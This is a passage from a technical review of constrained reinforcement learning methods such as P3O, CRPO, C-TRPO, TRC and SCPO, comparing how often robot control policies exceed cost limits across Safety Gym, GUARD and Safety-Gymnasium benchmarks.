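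P3O's final policies had lower average costs than CPO's on two tasks, with five random seeds each. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle under a cost limit of 50, P3O had an average cost of 46 and a reward of 254, while CPO had a cost of 58 and a reward of 214. On an apple-gathering task with a limit of 0.5, P3O's cost was 0.51 and CPO's was 0.73. P3O doesn't need to start from a policy that meets the limit, and in a navigation task it exceeded the hazard limit early in training before settling within it.

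P3O extends easily to several limits by adding one penalty for each. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses such a multi-limit version of P3O to train a walking humanoid.

### Switching objectives

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no penalties. At each iteration, it estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most *d* + η, where η is a small tolerance, the update aims only to increase reward; otherwise, it aims only to reduce cost. The method can start from any policy, and it responds to a measured violation at the next update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier may take several updates to rise and several more to fall.

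Xu and colleagues prove that after *T* updates, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many updates halve the violation. Halving it takes 16 times as many updates at the $1/T^{1/4}$ rate they cite for a primal-dual method. Their results hold for policies stored as tables and, with function approximation, for problems with infinitely many states.

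The guarantee covers the policy that CRPO returns at the end, which it picks at random from the iterates whose estimated cost was within the tolerance. It doesn't cover every policy used during training. Suppose the limit is 25, η is zero, and each update changes the robot's cost by 4. Starting from 23, the cost alternates between 23 and 27, and half of the iterates exceed the limit. Smaller updates would shrink the swings, but nothing in CRPO makes the cost rise more slowly as it approaches the limit.

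### Building the limit into the trust region

Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), by Milosevic and colleagues, does slow down. It adds a barrier to the measure of distance between policies, not to the objective:

$$D_C = D_{KL} + \beta D_\phi$$

The first term is the usual average KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the barrier term. Let $m_k$ be the current policy's margin, $d - J_C(\pi_k)$, and let *m* be the new policy's margin. If the barrier is a logarithm,

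$$D_\phi = \frac{m_k}{m} - 1 - \log\frac{m_k}{m}$$

This is zero if the margin stays the same, 0.31 if the margin falls from 10 to 5, and 6.7 if the margin falls from 10 to 1. It goes to infinity as *m* approaches zero, so a trust region with any finite cap δ contains only policies within the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can reduce the margin by at most about 13 percent. A margin of 10 could shrink to 8.7, then to 7.6, and so on, but could never reach zero.

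Because the objective is unchanged, this barrier doesn't have IPO's bias. Milosevic and colleagues study an idealised version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They prove that the policy never leaves the feasible set if it starts inside, and that it converges to an optimal feasible policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy that can represent any choice of action probabilities.

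### Why the usable version can leave the safe set

The exact divergence depends on the new policy's true cost, which is unknown until that policy acts. C-TRPO therefore uses a surrogate divergence based on the current policy's estimated margin and the predicted change in cost. These estimates are subject to the same errors as CPO's, which come from noisy batches and from averaging over the states that the old policy visited.

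The surrogate also weakens the barrier. For their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the function *x* log *x*, which performed better. The exact divergence for this function is still infinite at the limit, but the surrogate is not:

$$\bar{D}_\phi = m' \log\frac{m'}{m_k} + m_k - m'$$

Here *m*′ is the predicted margin. As *m*′ approaches zero, the expression approaches $m_k$, the margin left before the update. So when $\beta m_k$ is smaller than δ, the barrier term alone can't stop an update from using up the whole margin. C-TRPO still rejects any policy whose predicted cost is over the limit.

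The barrier still makes updates more conservative. Like TRPO, C-TRPO approximates the divergence with a quadratic, and the barrier adds $(\beta / m_k)\, b b^T$ to the matrix *H*. This term penalizes movement toward higher cost more heavily as the margin shrinks. In the two-parameter example with β = 1 and a margin of 0.05, C-TRPO takes the step (0.009, 0.195). It gains 0.205 in predicted reward and uses about a fifth of the margin, whereas CPO gains 0.244 and uses all of it.

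If the estimated cost goes over the limit, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost, as CPO does. It keeps reducing cost until the estimate is below a stricter limit, which was 80 percent of the original in the experiments. With a limit of 25, it would return to improving reward only once the estimate fell below 20. This prevents the policy from getting stuck at the boundary when training starts from an unsafe policy.

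*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces C-TRPO's trust region with a penalty like P3O's, so that it needs only first-order updates. The method is designed to allow unsafe policies during training and to produce a safe policy at the end.

### How C-TRPO performed

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark in the style of Safety Gym. Four tasks reward a robot for moving forward and penalise high speed, and the other four involve navigation. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows the final return for four of the methods, with the cost regret over the whole run in parentheses.

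| Task | CPO | PCPO | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,107 (1,324) | 1,710 (251) | 3,123 (11) | 3,099 (244) |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,824 (1,142) | 1,228 (81) | 3,020 (228) | 2,834 (105) |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,570 (117) | 4,632 (56) | 5,492 (0) | 5,513 (186) |
| HopperVelocity | 1,696 (3,568) | 1,285 (1,423) | 1,634 (14) | 1,669 (1,056) |
| CarButton | 1.1 (6,067) | 0.1 (7,334) | 0.2 (12,134) | 1.0 (6,300) |
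| PointGoal | 20.4 (2,532) | 18.8 (2,674) | 5.7 (1,215) | 20.9 (2,460) |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 (2,247) | 6.9 (4,060) | 0.9 (1,368) | 30.3 (1,466) |
| PointPush | 0.7 (2,701) | 1.3 (1,825) | 0.7 (832) | 0.9 (2,626) |

C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO throughout. Its cost regret was 70 to 91 percent lower on three of the speed tasks and 35 percent lower on RacecarCircle. On PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, the two methods differed by about 4 percent or less, a difference too small to mean much with five seeds. C-TRPO's final costs on those three tasks were 29.6, 27.1 and 36.8, all above 25, the usual limit for this benchmark. Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, but they base this on an average over all eight tasks.

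P3O had less regret than C-TRPO on six tasks. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the wide margin it keeps below the limit, which lowers its reward. The loss of reward is clear on PointGoal and RacecarCircle, where P3O barely learned the task, but on the speed tasks it got about as much reward as C-TRPO. Noise may explain the margin. With a standard error of 7.3, a policy with a true cost of 20 would appear to exceed a limit of 25 in about one batch out of four, and P3O would then apply its full penalty.

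IPO's results show that a barrier can lower reward without improving safety. On RacecarCircle, IPO had a return of only 1.5 and a cost regret of 5,927, both worse than CPO's.

Further tests suggest that the new trust region accounts for much of C-TRPO's improvement. Adding the stricter recovery limit to CPO also reduced violations, but C-TRPO without that limit still had less regret than CPO with it. On AntVelocity, C-TRPO's regret rose as Milosevic and colleagues added more noise to its cost estimates.

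| Method | Starting policy | Proved property | Main sources of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Any | CPO's bound on each update, looser from an unsafe policy | Surrogate error, especially after a long projection |
| FOCOPS | Feasible, for the theorem | CPO's bound, for an ideal policy | Imperfect imitation of that policy, slow multiplier |
| CUP | Any | Approximate constraint satisfaction | Estimation error, Lagrangian-style updates |
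| Lyapunov-based | Feasible baseline | Every iterate is feasible if cost values are exact | Estimated values, states not sampled |
| IPO | Strictly feasible | Loss of reward is at most *m*/*t* | Noise larger than the margin |
| P3O | Any | Same solutions as the constrained update if κ is large enough | Surrogate error, κ too small |
| CRPO | Any | Violation by the returned policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Reward updates that ignore cost |
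| C-TRPO | Feasible, for the theorem | No violations with exact gradients and infinitely small steps | Estimated margin, surrogate divergence |

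## What changes if the limit applies to bad episodes or single steps instead of the average?

A limit on bad episodes or single steps rules out dangerous policies that a limit on average cost allows. But the algorithm then has to estimate rarer events from the same amount of data, and the policy usually still has to break the limit to learn where it is.

### Ten episodes under four constraints

Suppose the Safety Gym robot runs ten episodes with costs of 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 120, and that these match the policy's overall distribution of episode costs. The average is 20, so the policy meets a limit of 25.

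A chance constraint is the every-episode guarantee described earlier, with *C* as an episode's total cost:

$$P(C > d) \le \varepsilon$$

It ignores how bad the bad episodes are. If the worst episode cost 1,000 instead of 120, the probability would stay the same. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for severity by averaging the cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

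$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \left( \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0, \, C - \eta)\right] \right)$$

With α = 0.1, the worst tenth is the single episode with a cost of 120, so the CVaR is 120. The formula gives the same value at η = 30, where only that episode is above η, by 90, and 30 + (0.1 × 90)/0.1 = 120. A policy whose CVaR is within the limit also meets the limit on average, and it meets the chance constraint with ε = α.

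A state-wise constraint requires $c_t \le w$ at every step. With *w* = 0, it is the every-step guarantee.

| Constraint | Value for the ten episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20 | Pass |
| At most 10 percent of episodes over 25 | 20 percent | Fail |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 25 | 120 | Fail |
| No step in a hazard | Broken in 7 episodes | Fail |

Trained policies can have the same problem. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports that CPO had an average cost of 19 on PointGoal, under the limit of 25, but its worst 10 percent of episodes averaged 139. In *BCPPO* (2026), which introduces a version of PPO that accounts for tail risk, 18 of 175 final policies met the limit on average but exceeded it in CVaR. Most combinations of method and task in that paper did not show this pattern.

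### TRC: CVaR in a trust region

CPO's surrogate works because an episode's cost is a sum over steps. CVaR doesn't split up this way. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, get around this by assuming that the total cost follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

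Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. At α = 0.125, the value Kim and Oh used, CVaR is the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations.

CPO already has a surrogate for the mean. For the standard deviation, TRC also needs the expected squared cost. If $C_t$ is the discounted cost from step *t* onward, then

$$C_t^2 = c_t^2 + 2\gamma\, c_t\, C_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, C_{t+1}^2$$

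A network can therefore learn the expected squared cost one step at a time, much as a critic learns expected cost. Advantages computed from the squared cost give a second surrogate, which TRC combines with the surrogate for expected cost to predict CVaR. The rest of the update follows CPO, including a recovery step that reduces only the predicted CVaR. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR but, as in CPO, drop the bound's divergence penalty in practice.

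They tested TRC on three Safety Gym robots with a CVaR limit of 0.025 per step. TRC's CVaR was 0.016 to 0.019. CPO's was 0.041 to 0.058, even though its average cost was below 0.025 on all three robots. But they calculated these CVaRs with the same Gaussian formula, which can underestimate CVaR when the tail is heavy. For the ten episodes above, the formula gives a CVaR of 81 at α = 0.1 instead of 120.

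A test on a real robot avoids this problem. Kim and Oh trained policies in simulation and used them to drive a Jackal, a small ground vehicle, around obstacles. TRC had no collisions in ten episodes, while CPO had four. Another CVaR method, WCSAC, also avoided collisions, but its total reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC. Ten episodes are too few to establish a low collision rate, because a policy that crashes in a quarter of episodes would have about a 6 percent chance of completing all ten without a collision.

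### Bounding the tail without assuming its shape

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also uses the mean and standard deviation, but it doesn't assume a Gaussian. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any λ > 0:

$$P(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

Suppose a policy's cost per episode has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 25. Then λ = 15, and the probability of reaching the limit is at most 25/(25 + 225) = 0.1. If the costs were Gaussian, the probability would be about 0.001. The bound is much higher because it has to cover the worst case with the same mean and standard deviation, which is a policy that costs 25 in one episode out of ten and about 8.33 in the others.

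To keep the bound at or below ε, the method requires

$$\mu + \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \le d$$

This is the same kind of constraint as TRC's, with a larger safety margin. At ε = 0.02, the limit must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the Gaussian CVaR formula would require 2.4.

To estimate the variance, the method keeps track of the cost $y_t$ accumulated before each step and gives the policy this number as part of its state. Without discounting, the squared cost of an episode is then a sum over steps:

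$$C^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2 y_t c_t\right)$$

In an episode with three hazard steps, the terms are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. The hundredth hazard step adds 199, so the constraint weighs most heavily against long stays in hazards.

The paper's experiments allowed at most 2 percent of episodes to exceed the limit and used 30 random seeds per task. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited energy budget, and in IcyLake, the agent has to avoid icy tiles on a small grid. The table shows the percentage of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, with the reward in parentheses. CPO used the chance constraint directly, with a cost of 1 for any episode over the limit, and CVaR-CPO limited CVaR.

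| Task | Cantelli method | CPO | CVaR-CPO | PPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2 (81) | 3.0 (203) | 3.8 (123) | 69.4 (1,321) |
| PointGoal | 1.1 (4.0) | 6.0 (12.1) | 1.5 (6.4) | 51.2 (69.0) |
| IcyLake | 1.6 (0.67) | 4.1 (0.96) | 2.0 (0.93) | 30.8 (1.0) |

The Cantelli method met the 2 percent requirement in every EcoAnt run and in 87 percent of runs on each of the other tasks. CPO met it only in 7 percent of IcyLake runs. But the Cantelli method earned less than half as much reward as CPO on EcoAnt and a third as much on PointGoal.

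The method's safety record on those two tasks is also partly due to the looseness of the Cantelli inequality. No run on either task satisfied the Cantelli constraint, which requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. It was typically only 6.1 above on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Even so, episodes exceeded the limit about two million times as often on EcoAnt as they would under a Gaussian distribution, and about 30,000 times as often on PointGoal. This is a serious concern for methods like TRC that assume a Gaussian.

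The paper also extends CPO's worst-case bound to the new update, but the bound has the same weakness at high discount factors, and the experiments used undiscounted costs.

### Why rare events are hard to estimate

A batch of 30 episodes can easily contain no bad ones, as in the earlier example of a policy with one disastrous episode in 40. If exactly 2 percent of a policy's episodes exceed the limit, no batch of 30 can give the correct estimate. A batch with no bad episodes gives 0 percent, and a batch with one gives 3.3 percent, which makes the policy appear to break a 2 percent constraint.

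*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* measures this difficulty by dividing the variance of an estimate by the square of the true value. With *N* episodes, this relative variance scales as 1/(*pN*) for a chance constraint, where *p* is the probability of exceeding the limit, and as 1/(α*N*) for CVaR. Estimating the worst 0.1 percent of episodes as precisely as the worst 10 percent therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes.

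For the Cantelli constraint, the relative variance scales as 1/(*fN*), where *f* is the fraction of episodes with any cost. This is an advantage when most episodes incur some cost, as on EcoAnt, where every movement uses energy. The advantage disappears when harm is rare, because a batch with no costs has a mean and variance of zero.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) makes learning from CVaR more data-efficient by using quantile gradients, which let every episode contribute to the update. But the data still have to include the kind of accident the designer wants to prevent.

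### Giving the policy a cost budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the limit into a budget that the policy can see. The budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and shrinks as the policy incurs costs:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

While the budget is at or above zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once it falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every remaining step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. A robot can learn to take a shortcut when it has 20 hazard steps left but avoid it when it has only 2. A standard CMDP policy can't make this distinction because its input doesn't include the cost incurred so far.

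Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the optimal policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so its coefficient still has to be chosen. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward in each episode but exceeds the budget in one episode out of 1,000, with a total penalty of 500 in that episode. The expected penalty is 0.5 per episode, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this, but a very large one can make training less stable. In a task with a double pendulum, penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outlying costs than a penalty of 100.

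On a simpler pendulum task, the method kept every test episode within the budget when combined with each of three standard algorithms, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some episodes. On the double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In tests with Safety Gym robots, the method exceeded the budget in a few episodes, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did so regularly. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard in a fixed place in the Safety Gym tests to avoid layouts in which no policy could succeed.

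The paper describes the pendulum policies as safe with probability 1, but its tests can't show that. Each policy was tested on 100 episodes, and a policy that exceeds its budget in 3 percent of episodes has about a 5 percent chance of staying within budget in all 100.

An operator can also change the budget without retraining the policy. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60.

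### Limiting the worst step

A budget of 25 still permits 25 steps in a hazard. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the highest cost of any single step. A separate constraint for every step would be impractical, so their method, SCPO, limits the expected maximum over an episode. It tracks the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and records only increases:

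$$D_t = \max(0, \; c_t - M_t)$$

If the costs are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the highest cost so far increases by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum, 0.4. Because the maximum is a sum over steps, SCPO can use a trust-region update like CPO's. In theory, SCPO also keeps each new policy within the limit by leaving the same kind of margin as the cautious version of CPO.

The guarantee covers the expected maximum, not every episode. If each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step, so a limit of 0.01 allows one such episode in 100. A limit of zero would rule out violations entirely, because a nonnegative quantity averages zero only if it is always zero. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments, but none of the trained policies met it.

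SCPO still had a lower final cost than CPO on all 14 tasks with tabulated results, with two random seeds each. For a drone flying among eight hazards, the average cost per episode was 0.048 with SCPO and 0.694 with CPO. For a simple robot driving among eight pillars, it was 0.259 with SCPO and 0.566 with CPO, and SCPO earned about 9 percent less reward.

Learning to predict the maximum is also difficult. Once the worst step of an episode has passed, the maximum stops increasing, so most of the values the cost network must learn are zero. Zhao and colleagues discarded many of these zeros during training, which improved both reward and safety on a drone task. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) goes further than SCPO by limiting an upper bound that the maximum should stay below with high probability.

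### When a stricter limit doesn't help

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal, including a visible budget and two methods that respond to CVaR. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought that average below 25 without losing much return, including an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit on average cost.

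The paper suggests that controlling the worst episodes requires a policy that can often finish an episode safely and with a high return. The running robots could do this, while safe episodes in the navigation tasks were rare or earned low returns. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but they show that a better definition of safety won't necessarily produce a safer policy.

A stricter constraint also doesn't identify unsafe actions in advance. Sootla and colleagues say their method doesn't address violations during training, and a policy has to exceed its budget before it incurs the penalty. Zhao and colleagues write that guaranteeing safety at every step of training is impossible without prior knowledge of how the system moves. They recommend a separate safety monitor in critical applications, even for trained SCPO policies.

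*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds such a monitor, a kind of shield, to SCPO during training. When the monitor corrects an action, the policy incurs an "imaginary cost" based on how unsafe the original action would have been, so it can learn from unsafe actions that were never carried out. Calculating this cost requires a simulator or another model that predicts the result of each action, and the paper assumes that these predictions are exact.

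## How much do these methods violate their limits during training in experiments?

CPO and the Lagrangian methods have both repeatedly exceeded their limits in published experiments, but results differ on which is safer. CPO appeared safer than a Lagrangian baseline in its first experiments, in 2017, but less safe than Lagrangian methods in a larger benchmark in 2019. Achiam was a lead author of both studies. In later comparisons, CPO again often broke its limit, but Lagrangian methods did not consistently do better.

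### The original CPO experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point that moves around a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task described earlier, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow safe region, which has no walls. In the Gather task, it receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The researchers trained the point and the ant on both tasks but the humanoid only on Circle. They used five random seeds for the point and ten for each of the other robots.

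| Experiment | Maximum steps per episode | Cost limit | Steps per batch | Episodes per batch, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 65 | 5 | 50,000 | 770 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 200 |

The baseline was a primal-dual method that took the same kind of trust-region step as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the weight of the penalty on cost. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five experiments. The baseline usually ended within the limit but often corrected too much or too little on the way.

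In Ant-Circle, the baseline roughly met its limit for about 350 iterations, or about 35 million steps at 100,000 steps per iteration. Then the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. The ant had been nearly safe partly because it couldn't yet run, so its earlier costs didn't predict what would happen once it could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties did even worse with the ant, as described earlier.

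Except in Point-Gather, the learning curves show the shaped cost, which includes the failure predictor's estimate, rather than the true cost. The comparison is fair because both methods faced the same shaped cost, but these curves don't show how many unsafe steps the robots took. The curves also average over seeds, and the paper doesn't count violations in individual runs.

### Safety Gym reverses the result

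Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran a much larger test in Safety Gym, which has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. The robots (the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) move to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles such as hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with any unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1, and the cost limit is again 25. The researchers trained each algorithm with three seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo.

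The table compares each method with unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. Violation is the final policy's cost above the limit divided by PPO's cost above the limit, and a policy within the limit scores zero.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
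| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

Suppose PPO has a cost of 75 per episode throughout training. CPO's violation ratio of 0.593 would then mean a final cost of about 55 per episode, and PPO-Lagrangian's ratio of 0.026 would mean about 26. Over 10 million steps, CPO's cost rate would mean about 485,000 unsafe steps and PPO-Lagrangian's about 184,000.

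A run succeeds on this benchmark if its cost rate is at most 0.025, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps with Point or Car and 2.5 million in Doggo's longer runs. Ray and colleagues describe the average training episode in such a run as satisfying the constraint, which is a much weaker claim than that every policy satisfied it.

The Lagrangian methods lowered constraint costs but also earned much lower returns. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, so they met the limit without learning much of the task. But with Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept more than half of PPO's return and had almost no violation, so inactivity alone doesn't explain the lower costs. CPO matched PPO's return with Point but was well over the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, regardless of return.

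They write that the result contradicts the 2017 paper and attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. They infer that the new environments are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. They also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in 2017, and they tuned every method by hand, so they warn against treating the scores as the best each method can do.

Smaller batches may have contributed too. Each update with Point or Car used 30 episodes, compared with at least 770 for the point robot in 2017. If episodes vary equally in both settings, the error in the average cost is about five times as large with the smaller batches. The Lagrangian methods used the same small batches, but their stored multiplier averages out some of the noise. Batch size can't be the full explanation, because CPO came close to its limit in Humanoid-Circle with batches of about 50 episodes.

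### GUARD and the limit of zero

In the GUARD benchmark, Zhao and colleagues tested CPO and related algorithms on 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, with two seeds each. Most runs lasted 6 million steps, but those with the ant and a two-legged walker lasted 30 million. Every method had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the final cost per episode for six of the tasks in which a robot drives, walks or flies to a goal. The number in parentheses is the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training.

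| Robot | TRPO, no constraint | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.5 (6.7) | 3.2 (3.6) | 3.7 (4.8) | 2.5 (3.4) |
| Ant | 8.0 (9.7) | 8.1 (9.2) | 8.9 (9.1) | 2.8 (5.6) |
| Walker | 9.8 (10.4) | 8.0 (8.2) | 10.0 (8.9) | 3.4 (5.3) |
| Humanoid | 8.2 (7.9) | 6.1 (7.4) | 6.8 (7.4) | 7.7 (6.6) |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 (29.3) | 22.1 (21.0) | 16.3 (21.1) | 2.1 (5.7) |
| Drone | 1.7 (1.2) | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.2 (0.3) | 1.0 (1.0) |

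None of these methods reached a final cost of zero in any of the 45 tests. TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a lower cost than CPO in 39 of them, and CPO ended with a higher return in 43. In ten tests, CPO's final cost was higher than that of TRPO, which ignores cost. For the ant in the table, the constraint made almost no difference, since CPO had a return of 60.2 and TRPO had 59.4. PCPO's projection didn't reliably help, since PCPO's final cost was lower than CPO's in 20 tests and higher in 25.

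A limit of zero favours Lagrangian methods on safety, so this result supports the Safety Gym ranking less strongly than it appears to. Cost is never negative, so the measured excess can't be either, and the multiplier can only rise. The method therefore becomes more cautious as training goes on, and the oscillation that causes so many violations at a limit of 25 can't occur in the same way. The zero limit is also unfair to IPO, which did badly on both reward and safety, because it leaves IPO's barrier undefined for any policy with a positive cost.

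GUARD also included a safety layer, a component that uses a learned linear model of cost to correct each action before the robot takes it. With the ant, the safety layer raised the final cost from 8.0 to 46.0. Zhao and colleagues explain that the linear model is inaccurate for a robot with such complex movements.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) defend a limit of zero as a clearer standard. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive limit turns part of the safety requirement into a setting to tune. But they say CPO often produces low costs and poor rewards at that limit, which is very different from what Zhao and colleagues describe.

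They show how this can happen even with exact calculations. Something similar can happen to the robot at the fork if all the reward lies beyond the gap. The best policy always turns right and then crosses slowly, at no cost. But if the robot sometimes crosses fast, turning right more often raises the expected cost, so CPO's recovery steps, which consider only cost, never make it do so. A robot that starts out turning right a tenth of the time would never earn more than about a tenth of the available reward.

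In GUARD, CPO had the opposite problem: its rewards and costs both stayed high. The tasks and code both differed, so these results reflect particular implementations as much as the algorithm. OmniSafe's shared code makes comparisons more consistent, but implementation choices in that code, such as when CPO may skip the cost constraint, also affect the results.

### More recent comparisons

Many newer studies use Safety-Gymnasium (2023), usually with the same limit of 25. In their tests of SGPC, Liu and colleagues compared CPO and CUP with Lagrangian versions of SAC and TD3, which learn from stored data as well as new data. For each method, they ran 100 test episodes with each of five trained policies. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the cost after training.

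| Task | CPO | CUP | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 35.2 ± 44.0 | 51.5 ± 70.1 | 22.1 ± 32.9 | 20.0 ± 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.4 ± 25.7 | 17.8 ± 19.1 | 195.3 ± 389.3 | 9.9 ± 5.4 |
| Hopper | 61.1 ± 87.1 | 10.9 ± 14.7 | 17.1 ± 34.1 | 72.9 ± 111.1 |
| Walker2d | 44.9 ± 87.9 | 119.4 ± 119.2 | 27.1 ± 36.9 | 14.1 ± 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 1.7 ± 6.3 | 13.8 ± 28.1 | 0.5 ± 4.3 | 28.6 ± 40.1 |
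| PointGoal | 19.4 ± 41.4 | 18.5 ± 24.6 | 21.3 ± 24.4 | 24.1 ± 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 29.6 ± 108.5 | 11.9 ± 23.9 | 25.9 ± 25.5 | 27.3 ± 25.3 |
| PointButton | 31.1 ± 36.4 | 24.4 ± 59.3 | 26.9 ± 46.7 | 16.5 ± 29.4 |

CPO's average was over the limit on six of the eight tasks, SAC-Lagrangian's on four, TD3-Lagrangian's on three and CUP's on two. Training lasted only 1 to 3 million steps, which puts CPO and CUP at a disadvantage because they discard each batch after using it. CPO's return on PointGoal was 7.1, compared with 20.4 in the C-TRPO experiments, where it trained for 10 million steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training ended.

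Other results are less favourable to Lagrangian methods. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while CPO stayed close to the limit or above it. The CSPO and C-TRPO papers also report poor safety results for Lagrangian methods.

The Safety Gym ranking has therefore held only in part. Several independent tests have again found that CPO violates its limits, so the 2017 results, in which it stayed near its limit, don't generalise. But the claim by Ray and colleagues that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints" hasn't held up well at a limit of 25. How the methods rank depends on the task, the length of training and the tuning.

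In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about seven other safe methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO, but they didn't test CPO. They built a simulator that runs on graphics processors and allows training up to 200 times as fast as comparable benchmarks, so they could train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. No method was best on all eight types of task.

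### What the usual measures miss

Many comparisons emphasise the final policy, which can give a misleading picture of training. In GUARD's humanoid task, CPO had a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, 6.1 against 7.7, but a higher cost rate. Over 6 million steps, CPO's total cost was about 44,000 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was about 40,000. Tomilin and colleagues use final costs for their main comparison and report violations during training in an appendix. Wagner and colleagues do not study safety during training because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

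Final tests may also use a different policy from the one used in training. A robot usually explores by adding randomness to its actions, and some researchers switch the randomness off for testing. The costs they measure may then differ from those the same network would have incurred during training.

The cost rate covers training, but a long run can make early harm look small. Suppose a Point robot has a cost of 160 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode for the next nine million. Its cost rate is 0.025, the target for a successful run, even though it spent 135,000 more steps in hazards during the first million than the limit allowed. If training continued at a cost of 10 per episode until 100 million steps, the cost rate would fall to 0.0115, although the early harm would be the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which cost regret would avoid.

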